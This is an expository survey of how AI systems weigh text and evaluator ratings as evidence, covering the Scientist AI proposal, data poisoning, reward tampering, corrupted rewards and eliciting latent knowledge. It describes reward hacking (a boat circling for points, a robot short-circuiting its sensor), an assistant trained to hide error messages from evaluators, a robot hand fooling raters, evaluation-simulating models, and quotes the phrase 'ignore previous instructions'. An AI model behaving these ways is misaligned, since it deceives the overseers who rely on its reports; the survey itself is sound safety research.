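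A system often can't tell whether ten pages are independent. If it assigns a 1% probability to nine of them having copied the tenth, the posterior probability of a claim that all ten assert falls from over 0.9999 to about 0.86. This is because ten independent pages would all assert a false claim with a probability of about one in ten million, while a single page that the others copy would assert it with probability 0.2. If all ten pages are wrong, copying is therefore much the more likely explanation. If the chance of copying is 50%, the posterior is only 0.34.

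Reports can depend on one another even when nobody copies. Ten teachers may each explain a bridge collapse in their own words after reading the same textbook. If the textbook is as reliable as the source in the example and the teachers simply believe it, their ten explanations also give a posterior of 0.31, and adding a thousand more such teachers would not change it.

### What next-word prediction aims at

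Pretraining does not ask a model for any of these posteriors. At each point in the text, the model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next, and training adjusts the weights to make the average loss smaller. Suppose that a fraction f of the passages that begin in a certain way continue with "flood" and the rest with "overloading". If the model gives "flood" probability q, its average loss is

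−f log q − (1 − f) log(1 − q),

which is smallest when q = f. The best prediction is therefore the frequency of the word in the text. If ten passages copied from one newspaper blame a flood and two others blame overloading, the model does best by giving "flood" a probability of 10/12, or 0.83. The ten copies count ten times. Removing duplicates helps, but it can miss articles that reword the same report.

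By the same rule, a model has to give a falsehood a high probability wherever most people would write it. TruthfulQA, a set of test questions from 2021, made this problem well known. Its questions cover popular misconceptions, such as what happens to someone who breaks a mirror. The TruthfulQA paper uses the term "imitative falsehoods" for false answers that models learn because people often write them. In its tests, the larger models of the time were generally less truthful, as one would expect if they were better at imitating people. Developers have since added training on feedback that discourages familiar misconceptions, and a current assistant will usually deny that a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck. But pretraining still has the same target, and evaluators can only correct falsehoods they recognise. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that each further repetition of a falsehood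 in the pretraining text also makes it harder to correct afterwards.

### Evidential closure

Bouyamourn (2023), in *Why LLMs Hallucinate, And How To Get (Evidential) Closure*, argues formally that predicting text can't guarantee truth. He calls a model faithful if its output agrees with its information about the world, and factual if that information is also correct. A model that only repeated a mistaken encyclopedia would be faithful without being factual. He argues that to be faithful, a model needs evidential closure, meaning that everything it outputs is synonymous with a claim for which it has evidence. He defines two sentences as synonymous if they are true in exactly the same circumstances.

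Let C be the training corpus and y the sentence to which a model trained on C assigns the highest probability, given a prompt. Bouyamourn proves that y can be false even if every sentence in C is true. For the proof, suppose that every sentence in C is true and that y is "The Alden bridge had four piers", which is not synonymous with any sentence in C. C is true in one possible world where the bridge had four piers and in another where it had three. Training uses only the sentences in C, so it produces the same model in both worlds. It therefore cannot rule out that the bridge actually had three piers, in which case y is false.

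The proof assumes that every sentence is unambiguous and describes exactly one state of the world. It also ignores how the parts of a sentence combine. Bouyamourn acknowledges that many real sentences are vague or have no truth-value. The more important assumption is that truth-values are not an input to training, so once the corpus is fixed, the truth makes no difference to the output. This is correct for pretraining. In his example, a model might assign a higher probability to "Donald Trump won the 2020 presidential election" than to the true sentence that Joe Biden won, given its corpus and prompt. But the truth usually does affect a model's answers, because it affects what people write. If Trump had won, newspapers would have written different things and the corpus would have been different.

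The theorems therefore show that a false answer is always possible, but not how often one occurs. A historian who works only from archives is in the same position, because different pasts could have left the same documents, and so is anyone whose evidence gives a claim a posterior probability below 1.

Bouyamourn proposes a procedure called Learn-Babble-Prune to obtain evidential closure. Developers first designate a set of verified sentences, for instance from an online encyclopedia, and add paraphrases of them. A language model then generates an answer. The system prints the answer if it is in the set and "I don't know" otherwise. A system with sensors could build the set from its own observations, if it also learned which sentences describe them. Bouyamourn notes that an encyclopedia's authors have already done this observing and describing.

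Such a system can't output more than its developers have verified, and Bouyamourn expects collecting evidence to limit it more than model size does. Read strictly, the definition even forbids valid inferences. "The bridge had four piers" entails "The bridge had more than two piers," but the sentences are not synonymous, so the system could not output the second on the basis of the first. The procedure also can't represent a claim as having a probability of 0.31, because whoever assembles the evidence set has to either accept the claim or leave it out.

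### How the Scientist AI would record text

Bengio and colleagues want to keep such claims and estimate their probabilities. Their proposed system, the Scientist AI, is built around a neural network called the Predictor. Given a statement y and some context x, the Predictor returns Q(y | x), an estimate of the probability that y is true if x is. Each statement has its own variable, which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The statement's wording is meant to define the variable, so that the Predictor can answer questions about variables that never appeared in its training data.

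Before training, software would turn raw text into two kinds of records. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a computation that someone has run, or a proven statement. A communication act records that a source said something, without asserting that it is true, and includes the source, venue and time. Ordinary text would be treated as a communication act by default. Bengio and colleagues give the example of the Flat Earth Society, which claimed in its list of frequently asked questions in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s². The acceleration itself would be a hypothesis, to which the Predictor should assign a very low probability because it conflicts with most of the other data.

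The two kinds of record use different syntax, and factual syntax can also express hypotheses. A user can ask in factual syntax how probable it is that the Earth is accelerating upward, without committing anyone to an answer. A user can also ask what a member of the society would say. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio calls the rewriting step "truthification" and says that questions about what people would write should get the same answers as they would from an ordinary language model. Bengio and colleagues argue that one could in principle recover next-word predictions from the Predictor, because the rewritten data adds information about the text without removing any.

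The target of training is the posterior over statements:

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n).

Here D_n is the set of n records, and P_0 is a prior over causal models, which describe how some facts bring about others, including what leads people to write what they write. The prior should favour models with short descriptions and give every model some probability. Bengio and colleagues require the training objective to reach its minimum only when the Predictor's answers equal this posterior, but they do not give a formula for the objective. They call the posterior honest because it depends only on the prior, the possible models and the data, not on what would happen if someone heard the answer. An honest answer in this sense can still be wrong if the data are misleading.

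This formula has the same form as Williamson's evidential probability, P(h | K), with the dataset in place of everything the subject knows. Both condition only on truths, at least if the records are correct. Williamson lets a conclusion become evidence once the subject knows it, but the Scientist AI keeps the truth of a reported claim as a latent variable, however probable it becomes. This prevents one uncertain inference from serving as a fixed premise for the next, so it avoids the problem of evidence growing by small steps. But it also means the Predictor will never treat the collapse of the Alden bridge as settled, even if every document about it is genuine.

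The same paper describes a guardrail that withholds risky predictions, and it bounds, under further assumptions, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor.

### A contested claim, worked through

Suppose people disagree about whether a new drug, compound C, lowers blood pressure. The manufacturer claims in a press release that it does, and thirty news sites repeat the release. A university team reports the same in an article based on its own laboratory work. A pharmacologist writes in a blog post that C has no effect. The dataset also includes measurements from a trial in which blood pressure fell more in patients who took C than in those who took a placebo. The prior probability that C works is again 0.1, and the other probabilities are invented for illustration.

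| Record | Kind of record | Probability if C works | Probability if it doesn't | Posterior so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer says C works | Communication act | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.14 |
| Thirty news sites repeat this | Communication acts | Same as in the next column | Same as in the previous column | 0.14 |
| The university team says C works | Communication act | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.40 |
| The pharmacologist says C has no effect | Communication act | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
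| Blood pressure fell more with C than with placebo | Factual observation | 0.6 | 0.03 | 0.82 |

Before the trial, 32 of the 33 texts say that C works. If they all used the same opening words, a next-word predictor would do best by giving that answer a probability of 0.97. The posterior probability that C works is only 0.18, because the manufacturer would probably have praised its drug anyway, the news sites add no evidence, and the pharmacologist's objection counts against the university team's article. The trial raises the posterior to 0.82. It stays below 1 because the measured difference could be due to chance or to a flaw in the trial.

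The Predictor would have to learn the probabilities in the middle columns from other records, such as earlier press releases about drugs that researchers later tested. It needs the metadata to do this, because the press release and the university article may both contain the sentence "C lowers blood pressure."

The Predictor would learn the claim's probability with the help of a second component, the Explainer, which suggests hypotheses that might account for a record. For the university article, the Explainer might suggest that the team wanted further funding. Bengio and colleagues also require it to include the hypothesis that the claim itself is true whenever somebody asserts one. So to predict whether the team would say that C works, the system has to use a probability that C does work. If that probability is p, the prediction is

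0.8p + 0.2(1 − p).

When p is 0.14, its value before the article, the prediction is about 0.29. The error in this prediction provides a training signal about C, even if nobody has measured the effect of C directly. The best fit to the article alone would be p = 1, which would make the prediction 0.8. The objective must therefore have its minimum at the posterior, so that the prior and the other records keep p from rising too far.

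After training, the system can use the Explainer to improve an answer. It samples several sets of hypotheses, uses the Predictor to estimate how probable each one is, and averages the results. It can also show the hypotheses to the user. The Explainer only determines which hypotheses are considered, so one that it never generates can't correct the average. If it omits the possibility that the news sites copied the press release, the system may count one report as thirty.

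### Requirements without an algorithm

Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualized data must be like but say explicitly that they don't provide a completed algorithm for producing it. A program can easily attach an address and a date to each web page it downloads, but working out who is asserting what is much harder. In the newspaper sentence "The mayor denied that the council had known, but its minutes show that it had," the journalist asserts that the council knew, the mayor denied it, and the minutes are a further document that the journalist may have misread. A useful set of records would record the assertion, the denial and the minutes separately. Irony, unattributed quotations and anonymous pages make the task harder still.

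Only software could record who said what across trillions of words, and a language model is the obvious tool. But that model would have learned from text without such records. If it had absorbed a popular falsehood, it might mistake a report of the falsehood for an established fact. Bengio and colleagues do not want to start the Predictor from a pretrained language model, but using one to prepare the data could reintroduce some of the same errors.

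Their reply to the general worry is that errors should be rare, and that developers can check the data and make the system more cautious where safety depends on the answer. Checks before training would help, but it is less clear that the Predictor could become cautious in the right places. The mathematics assumes that every record is true, so the posterior gives even a false record a probability of 1. Any reason to doubt that record in particular must therefore come from outside the posterior.

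One remedy would be to record even measurements as reports, for instance that a certain hospital's database gives a certain blood pressure. The Predictor could then allow for a faulty device or a typing error. But this would leave it fewer factual observations to learn from.

### Who decides what enters as fact

Somebody still has to apply the rule that only measurements, computations and proofs enter as facts, and its application differs across published examples. LawZero lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" among its factual statements. Bengio and colleagues write "The Earth orbits the Sun" in factual syntax as a verified fact, but they also say that the system should treat people's statements of scientific theories as communication acts and need not accept the current consensus. They let the pipeline's designers give some scientific statements factual status. In his talk,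 Bengio classes even claims in scientific papers as communication acts.

Part of the disagreement disappears if the statement about smoking is only a hypothesis written in factual syntax. It can then be true or false, but nobody has recorded it as true, and the Predictor has to estimate its probability. The data should explicitly mark whether the statement is a hypothesis or an observation, because entering it as an observation would fix its probability at 1.

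It seems best to record scientific conclusions as reports, even when no expert doubts them. The system can still become nearly certain of well-supported claims. Ten independent reports of modest quality already brought the probability in the first example above 0.9999, and researchers have studied smoking far more often than that. Recording a claim as fact would do the most harm where the reports are few or depend on one another, because the designers' opinion would take the place of the missing evidence. Measurements need some of the same care. LawZero gives the average temperature in Zagreb in 2024 as a factual statement, but somebody had to choose the weather stations and combine their readings.

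Moral claims raise a different problem. Some philosophers think "torture is wrong" is true or false, while others think it expresses an attitude and is neither. Bengio and colleagues reply that they can record such claims without settling this dispute, since everyone agrees that it is true or false that a certain person said "torture is wrong". They claim accuracy only for statements that have a definite truth value, and don't promise that the system would converge on moral truth.

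This reply works for the record, but the philosophical question still matters when the Explainer needs a hypothesis. The Explainer must assess whether a claim is true if the speaker asserted one, but not if she only expressed an attitude. Bengio and colleagues treat "Red is the best color" as the expression of a preference, so somebody must also decide whether "torture is wrong" expresses an attitude too or asserts a claim, as "torture is common" does. The system could treat that question as uncertain too, but the requirements don't explain how.

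### Fields with no direct factual data

Factual observations will be plentiful in mathematics and some sciences, but rare in fields such as ancient history. Since historical claims will appear in the Predictor's training data almost entirely as communication acts, it might not learn to use factual syntax properly for them. If asked whether a king murdered his brother, it might instead estimate how likely historians are to say that he did.

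Bengio and colleagues answer that the hypothesis required of the Explainer makes factual syntax useful in every field. Whenever a historian asserts that the king was a murderer, training has to include the hypothesis that he was one. This gives the statement a variable but doesn't ensure that the variable represents whether he was. A variable representing the consensus among historians could predict what they write just as well, and perhaps better.

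To exclude this, the proposal relies on two assumptions. One is that, with enough data, the most probable causal models will usually explain reports through facts about the world. Bengio and colleagues argue that facts generally cause beliefs, and beliefs cause people to write. A single fact can also explain many reports in different languages and contexts, where an account without it would need a separate explanation for each. Facts also constrain one another, whereas two contradictory assertions can both have been made. For example, if the king was abroad on the day of the murder, that affects what we should expect to find in letters, treaties and coins.

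The other assumption is that the Predictor will understand factual statements as people intend them. The same words appear in reports, paraphrases, denials and measurements, and the simplest way to handle them all should be to give the words one consistent meaning. A hidden meaning would take extra information to describe, so it would have to improve predictions of the data enough to make up for that.

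These arguments are plausible for claims that people report independently and usually get right, but weaker where everyone relies on the same source. If a single chronicle accused the king and all later historians followed it, the chronicle's content explains what they wrote, and the murder would explain only why the chronicler made the accusation. A good posterior would include both the murder and the chronicle's content as variables and remain uncertain about the murder. A Predictor that had merged the two would assign high probability to the consensus.

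As with the probes for truth, only cases in which common opinion is wrong can separate the two meanings. Suppose the dataset contains 50 measured facts of this kind, all from medicine. The Predictor must then apply what it learned from them to history because both fields use the same word, "true". People seem to do this without much trouble, and language models may too, but this would have to be tested.

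*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines an answer as truthful if it is true, and as honest if the system believes it. Training that rewards true answers may still produce a system that is dishonest on questions unlike those in training. This result doesn't refute the Scientist AI proposal, which has a different training target. Still, correct answers about measured facts would not by themselves show that the Predictor's answers about kings express its own best estimate.

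Bengio and colleagues describe both assumptions as unproven premises that researchers should test in any actual system. They suggest comparing the system's answers to pairs of questions that differ only in whether they use factual or communication-act syntax. Researchers could also check whether the answers stay consistent under translation and paraphrase, and whether factual syntax works for subjects that the training data covered mostly through communication acts. When asked in his talk which part of the programme might be hardest, Bengio named the possibility that latent variables drift in meaning. He said he had arguments against it but couldn't completely rule it out.

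The accuracy results also assume that some available causal model is correct, that the data become informative enough as they grow, and that the Predictor's answers approach the posterior on the questions people actually ask. Bengio and colleagues prove from the last assumption that cases where the Predictor is confident without support from the posterior become very rare. The proof is short because the assumption already contains most of the result. It also compares the Predictor with the posterior, not with the world, so it gives no protection if the records themselves support a false conclusion.

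The paper is theoretical and leaves empirical validation to future work. Fornasiere and colleagues say that the project is under way and that they plan to evaluate each component at increasing scales. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chip manufacturer NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero would use to train and evaluate core components of the Scientist AI.

### Adversarial data

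Suppose someone floods the internet with pages that say the Earth is flat. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that ordinary pretraining would lead a model to repeat the claim, while a model trained on contextualized data would mainly learn more about the people who make it. They are right if the pages copy one another or if their authors would say the same thing whatever the shape of the Earth. But many independent reports should raise the probability of a claim, so contextualization can't make repetition harmless in general, and the system has to find out which kind of repetition it is dealing with.

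An attacker can make this difficult even if every record is true. Suppose one person opens ten accounts under different names and uses each to assert the claim from the first example. The records correctly show that ten accounts asserted it, but if the Predictor treats the accounts as independent, it will give the claim a probability of over 99.99% when the probability should be 31% at most. Recording the name of each account may even make this mistake more likely. To avoid it, the Explainer would have to propose that one person controls all ten accounts, and other records, such as when the accounts were opened, would have to make this plausible.

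Selective collection can do as much damage. Suppose twenty independent sources examine the same claim. Each would assert it with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false, and would otherwise say nothing. If ten assert it and ten say nothing, the probability stays at 0.1, because each assertion multiplies the odds by 4 and each silence divides them by 4. If somebody removes the silent sources from the dataset, the remaining ten reports are still genuine, correctly labelled and independent, but a Predictor that doesn't know about the selection will again be over 99.99% confident. The formal model can represent this selection because it includes variables for which observations enter the dataset. But the Predictor could correct for the missing sources only if it had some evidence of how the collector chose.

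Bengio and colleagues assume that nobody has chosen the data to make the posterior produce a particular effect, and they leave such attacks out of their analysis. They think such an effect would be difficult to achieve deliberately, especially once the data are contextualized, and very unlikely to arise by accident. They also expect some protection because the system treats text as a record of what a source said. A planted falsehood therefore has to compete with other explanations, and an instruction hidden in a web page, such as "ignore previous instructions", gives the system no reason to obey it. They concede that this doesn't rule out attacks that change the data on a large scale or target the contextualizing software.

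When a member of the audience raised poisoned data, Bengio added that developers must secure the collection process and make sure that text attributed to a web page came from it. This would stop an attacker from forging a source label, but it would not reveal that ten labels belong to one person, or that ten other sources had nothing to report.

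## Evaluators' reports as evidence: formal results and experiments

An evaluator's rating is also a report. Ordinary feedback training combines many ratings into a numerical score, the reward, and adjusts the system's weights to raise that score. It doesn't keep each rating as a record that the system could weigh against others. What a system could learn from its ratings therefore depends on how developers turn them into a reward and on what the evaluators could see when they gave them.

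### From preferences to a reward

In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), evaluators compare two outputs and choose one. Developers fit a reward function that makes the evaluators' choices as probable as possible, then train the model to produce outputs with a high reward. The Bradley-Terry formula connects choices to rewards. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, write it as

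P(A preferred to B) = σ( β × (G(A) − G(B)) ), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x).

G(A) is how valuable output A is to the evaluator, and β measures how closely her choices follow those values. If two outputs are equally valuable to her, she picks each with probability one half. If β is very large, she almost always picks the one she values more.

Suppose β = 1 and raters prefer answer A to answer B 75% of the time. By the formula, A's reward is then ln(0.75/0.25) ≈ 1.10 higher than B's. If raters also prefer B to C 75% of the time, A's reward is 2.20 higher than C's, and the formula predicts that raters will prefer A to C 90% of the time.

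Comparisons determine only the differences between rewards, so adding 100 to every reward would leave all the predicted choices the same. This doesn't matter for choosing the best available output, but preferences alone never establish that any output is good. Raters can still rank three false explanations of why the Alden bridge fell, and the model will learn to give the one they like best.

The formula also assumes that an evaluator's choices depend on how good the outputs are, apart from random errors that are more common when the outputs are close in value. It has no term for a systematic mistake. Suppose exactly one of two answers, A and B, is correct, both are equally likely to be correct, and 90% of raters prefer A. If each rater checked an archive, and such a check finds the correct answer nine times in ten, a single preference for A raises the probability that A is correct from 0.5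 to 0.9. If the raters chose the more fluent answer, and fluency is unrelated to accuracy, the probability stays at 0.5. The formula gives A a reward 2.20 higher than B's in both cases. Collecting more ratings from the second group would give a more precise estimate of how often they prefer A, but no evidence about which answer is correct.

### Reward as a target and reward as evidence

Textbooks on reinforcement learning treat reward as the thing an agent should maximize. One can also treat it as evidence about something else that the agent should care about. The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx defends this second view for people and other animals in the talk *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026). De Font-Reaulx starts from the fact that, in standard theory, an agent both learns from reward and tries to get it.

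A mouse that hears a sound and then finds cheese shows how the signal works. Temporal-difference learning, a standard model of such cases, calculates an error

δ = r + V(s′) − V(s),

where r is the reward, V(s) is the value the mouse expected on hearing the sound, and V(s′) is the value it expects from then on. If it expected nothing and the cheese gives a reward of 1, the error is 1, and the mouse raises its estimate for the sound by that amount. Next time, the sound itself predicts something good.

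For this purpose, reward should be simple and innate, like the response to high-calorie food. But if people also aim at those innate signals, they value science and love only as ways of getting them, and the best life would be spent pressing a button that triggers them. Some theorists say instead that reward comes from achieving acquired goals, such as proving a conjecture. De Font-Reaulx objects that acquiring a goal looks like a kind of learning, and learning already needs something to aim at.

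He solves the puzzle by separating the two jobs. The reward signal is evidence about what he calls basic value, a hidden quantity that the mind estimates and tries to increase. He compares it with vision, in which a signal from the retina helps us judge how far away an object is, although our judgment is about the object and not about the retina. Setting off the signal with a button is then like creating an optical illusion. It produces misleading evidence, which a rational agent can discount once it knows the source. Reasoning can also change the estimate without any new reward, as when someone reads that a donut has 600 calories and wants it less. (Despite the name, this evidentialism is separate from Conee and Feldman's theory of justification.)

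In a simple formal version of the idea, a hidden parameter determines basic value, and the agent uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about that parameter after each signal. Under some technical assumptions, temporal-difference learning can also reach the correct values if the signal is right on average in each situation. Random errors then cancel out, but a systematic error keeps the agent's estimates wrong however long it learns. This happens, for instance, if healthy eating has basic value but the signal responds to sugar. De Font-Reaulx doesn't claim that anything in the world has to correspond to basic value. For example, someone could organise his whole life around holiness even if nothing is holy.

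This account fits some AI systems better than others. A model that runs its code, reads the test results in its prompt and tries again observes something like a reward. In ordinary feedback training, however, the training algorithm uses the reward, and the model doesn't receive it as input. The weights can change without the model representing that anyone rated its answer. In that case, if evidence is knowledge (E=K), the rating is not part of the model's evidence.

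For a system that does represent its rewards, how those rewards are interpreted affects how it should act. The forum commenter paul dfr suggests that an agent unsure whether its reward signal is accurate would rationally hesitate to do anything irreversible, because it might later find that what it thought was valuable was not.

### What no reward can settle

An agent that treats rewards as evidence must still work out what they are evidence of. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) analyse an idealised agent that learns its goal from what it observes in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. They find that the agent can never separate the message, here the reward, from what the message is about. If people send a large reward because they are satisfied with something in the world, the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied them.

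In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen describes a magic box that displays a number from 0 to 1, which accurately reports how good the world is. A camera films the display, and software reads the number and passes it to the agent as a reward. One hypothesis is that the agent's goal is to make the world better, and another is that its goal is to increase the number it receives. Both hypotheses fit every reward as long as the equipment works.

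Suppose the agent tests the second hypothesis by holding a card with "1" written on it in front of the camera, and its reward jumps to 1. The agent has achieved its goal if the second hypothesis is right, but has only sent itself a false message if the first is right. Both hypotheses predict this result, so the experiment doesn't refute either of them. The likelihood ratio is 1, so by Bayes' rule an agent that starts with odds of 3 to 1 in favour of improving the world will still have those odds after a million such rewards.

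The agent's starting assumptions and its other evidence therefore matter a great deal. We can't refute every strange hypothesis about our own lives by observation either, and we usually give such hypotheses little weight. A language model has also read a great deal about why people rate things. It may have learned that teachers mark essays to help pupils write better, which is a reason to think the mark is not the point of the essay. But it has also read about pupils who write whatever the examiner wants to hear. Cohen and colleagues' argument concerns an ideal agent that plans to achieve a learned goal, so it doesn't establish what a language model trained on ratings will take its goal to be.

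A similar problem arises for a single task. Suppose a model repairs a program and the evaluator approves. The repair may work, or the evaluator may have approved a repair that doesn't. Williamson did not develop E=K for rewards, but we can extend it to this case. If the model knows only that the evaluator approved, then the approval is its evidence, and it still has to infer whether the repair works. To do so, it needs to know something about how reliable she is. It can't learn this from her approvals alone, because a careful evaluator and a careless one might both have approved.

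If the model has run the program and knows that it still crashes, its evidence rules out that the repair works, even though the evaluator approved it. After enough cases like this, the model could work out whether she approves repairs that work or repairs that look tidy. So E=K favours the hypothesis about the task over the hypothesis about the report only if the model knows something beyond the reports. That knowledge can come from the task itself or from an independent record of how often the evaluator was right.

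### Corrupted rewards

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, ask how well an agent can do when some of its rewards are wrong. Their model gives each state (a situation the agent can be in) a true reward and an observed reward, both between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, an agent that two researchers trained on a boat-racing game learned to get a high score by circling in a small lagoon and hitting the same targets, but it lost every race. In another, an imaginary household robot learns that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading.

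They measure failure by regret, which is how much less true reward the agent gets than it would have got by acting in the best way from the start. Their first result is that, if any true rewards and any pattern of corruption are possible, no agent can guarantee less than half of the greatest possible regret. To prove this, they pair each possible world with a mirror world in which the true rewards are reversed, so that 0.9 becomes 0.1, but the observed rewards are the same. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in both. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at each step, so doing well in one world requires doing badly in the other. The robot might suspect that the reward in the shower is false and bake cakes instead, but for all it can tell, the reward for cakes is the false one.

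This result allows any kind of corruption, which is a very pessimistic assumption. The next result is more surprising because it holds for a much easier task, in which only a limited number of states are corrupt, the agent can reach any state and stay there, and many states have a high true reward. Everitt and colleagues show that even an agent that uses observed rewards only as evidence about true ones, much as de Font-Reaulx recommends, can end up with an average regret of 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With 100 such states, that is 0.99 out of a possible 1.

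The agent fails because it can't find out which states are corrupt. After exploring, it settles in the state whose observed reward seems the best sign of a high true reward, and that state may be corrupt. Everitt and colleagues construct this worst case for their proof, so it isn't an estimate of how often such agents fail. The proof shows that treating rewards as evidence isn't enough to protect an agent that has no other evidence.

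One proposal is to let the agent learn about a state's reward while it is in a different state. An ordinary agent observes a state's reward only when it is in that state, so if the state exaggerates its reward, no other observation contradicts it. Suppose there are two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of them is corrupt. An ordinary agent that observes 0 in the first and 1 in the second can't tell whether the true rewards are 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 1. If the agent can instead observe both rewards from each state, and it observes 0 and 1 both times, then the true rewards must be 0 and 1, because any other answer would mean that both states were corrupt.

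More generally, if at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn the true reward of any state it can observe from more than 2q states, because the majority of those observations must be right. It can also learn the reward from a single state that the designers have made safe, such as the laboratory where they built it. Everitt and colleagues suggest that human stories, or occasional careful evaluations by a person, could provide this kind of information from outside the state being evaluated.

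A majority helps only if the errors don't all have the same cause. Five accurate observers outvote two mistaken ones, but if one persuasive answer has misled every evaluator, their unanimous approval is no better evidence than a single approval. Everitt and colleagues say that their limit on the number of corrupt states suits faulty sensors, but that modelling irrational or mistaken people probably requires different assumptions.

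### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Lang and colleagues study one common reason people make mistakes in the same direction, which is that they can't see everything the system did. For instance, a person who clicks thumbs-up on a ChatGPT answer usually hasn't seen the web pages ChatGPT consulted. In Lang and colleagues' model, the evaluator sees some observations, forms a belief about what happened, and makes Bradley-Terry choices based on how valuable she expects it to have been.

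Their main example is an assistant that installs software while the evaluator reads a log. The assistant can use a command that hides error messages. Suppose, using invented values, that a successful installation is worth 3, not trying is worth 0, a failure with a visible error −5, and a failure with a hidden error −6. If the installation works half the time, an attempt is worth −1 on average with visible errors and −1.5 with hidden errors, so the best choice is not to try.

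A successful installation appears in the log, but if the log has no entry, the evaluator can't tell whether the assistant didn't try or hid an error. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that it hid an error. She values a log with no entry at −0.6.

| What the assistant does | True value | Value to a trusting evaluator (10%) | Value to a suspicious evaluator (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't try | 0 | −0.6 | −5.4 |
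| Tries, with errors visible | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Tries, with errors hidden | −1.5 | 1.2 | −1.2 |

With the trusting evaluator, RLHF trains the assistant to hide errors, which is the worst of the three choices. With the suspicious evaluator, it trains the assistant to attempt an installation that isn't worth attempting, because doing nothing looks like hiding a failure.

Lang and colleagues call the first problem deceptive inflation. The system makes the evaluator overestimate its performance more than the best possible behaviour would, so it looks better to her. They call the second problem overjustification. The system makes her underestimate its performance less than the best possible behaviour would, but it performs worse as a result. They compare this to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting detailing last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. Neither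 definition requires the system to intend anything.

They prove that RLHF leads to at least one of these problems whenever the behaviour that looks best differs from the behaviour that is best. The gap between how good behaviour looks and how good it is equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. Behaviour that looks better than the best behaviour, but is worse, has a larger gap than the best behaviour does, so it must have a larger average overestimate, a smaller average underestimate, or both.

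The theorem assumes that each situation always produces the same observations, that comparisons are unlimited, and that a single evaluator with fixed values makes choices that follow the formula. Lang and colleagues think real evaluators are likely to cause problems at least as bad. An evaluator who knew exactly how the system behaves and reasoned perfectly would not be fooled on average, even if she observed nothing, but she would have little need to rate anything. The result also applies to direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains on comparisons without fitting a separate reward function.

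### Modelling what the evaluator believed

If developers knew what the evaluator believed, they could interpret her ratings more accurately. Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated evaluator in four versions of their installation examples. Standard RLHF never found the best action. Including the evaluator's beliefs in the calculation led to the best action in three of the four versions, although they attributed one of these successes to luck.

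In the remaining case, the feedback didn't contain enough information. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant used the command that hides errors, so the evaluator's choices reveal only the average value of these two outcomes. A reward function that gives an enormous reward for succeeding with the command fits her choices perfectly, and it would train the assistant to hide errors. More comparisons can't remove this ambiguity. Lang and colleagues prove that where there is no such ambiguity, small mistakes about what the evaluator believes lead only to small mistakes about what she values.

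In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) assume that an evaluator thinks in terms of features, such as whether the code works, because people don't form beliefs about every detail of what a computer did. Her rating is the sum of the values she gives the features, each multiplied by how strongly she believes the feature is present. The true value of the behaviour is calculated the same way, but with how strongly each feature is actually present in place of her belief.

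They apply this to a 2017 experiment in which researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. In some of the videos shown to evaluators, the hand was only in front of the ball but appeared to be holding it. The evaluators rated these videos highly, so the robot learned to put its hand in front of the ball instead of grasping it. If the developers had known that the evaluators believed the hand was holding the ball, they could have concluded that grasping was valuable and given no reward for being in front of it.

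We can infer how much an evaluator values each feature of an answer from her ratings only if her beliefs about the answers vary enough. Suppose she believes that every clear answer is correct and every unclear one is wrong, and she gives the clear ones 5 and the others 0. We can tell that clarity and correctness are worth 5 together, but not how much each is worth. If she then gives 1 to an answer she believes is clear but wrong, we can infer that clarity is worth 1 and correctness 4. Lang and Forré prove that we can work out the values when her beliefs cover, in a suitable mathematical sense, all the possible combinations of features.

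In effect, developers would have to track the provenance of ratings by recording what each evaluator saw and working out what she would have believed after seeing it, instead of keeping only her choice. Lang and Forré accept that nobody can list all the features a person uses. They suggest adapting a large pretrained model to represent a wide enough range of features to include the evaluator's, but they leave testing this idea to others. Even a perfect model of her beliefs would only help developers work out what she values, and would not help her determine whether the code works.

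### Eliciting latent knowledge

An evaluator can also ask the system itself. If a model has detected a bug in the code, the evaluator could learn of it this way, provided the model answers honestly. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described how difficult it is to train a model to answer honestly in such cases, and called this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The knowledge is latent because it concerns things the evaluator can't observe.

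*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, by Korbinian Friedl and colleagues, describes an example in which developers train a model to report whether code is correct. A human engineer labels the training examples, which are all simple enough for her to label correctly. The model could earn full reward by reporting whether the code is correct, or by reporting whether the engineer would think it is. The two strategies give the same answers throughout training but differ when the code contains a bug too subtle for her to notice. Friedl and colleagues call a system that follows the second strategy an evaluation simulator.

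The first theorem is that if a model can predict some of the mistakes evaluators make during training, every fully capable system becomes an evaluation simulator. For example, suppose the engineer always overlooks a certain kind of memory error. When the model detects one, its best guess is that the code is wrong, but it gets the reward only if it says the code is right. Random mistakes don't have this effect. If the engineer mislabels 10% of the examples for no discernible reason, a model that always tells the truth still agrees with her 90% of the time and can't do better.

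Their second theorem applies even if the engineer makes no mistakes in training. It assumes that she would make mistakes in some situation outside the training set, and that, for all the developers know, the training method might produce any system that does perfectly in training. Under these assumptions, the method might produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest system. The proof is that the simulator also earns full reward on every training example.

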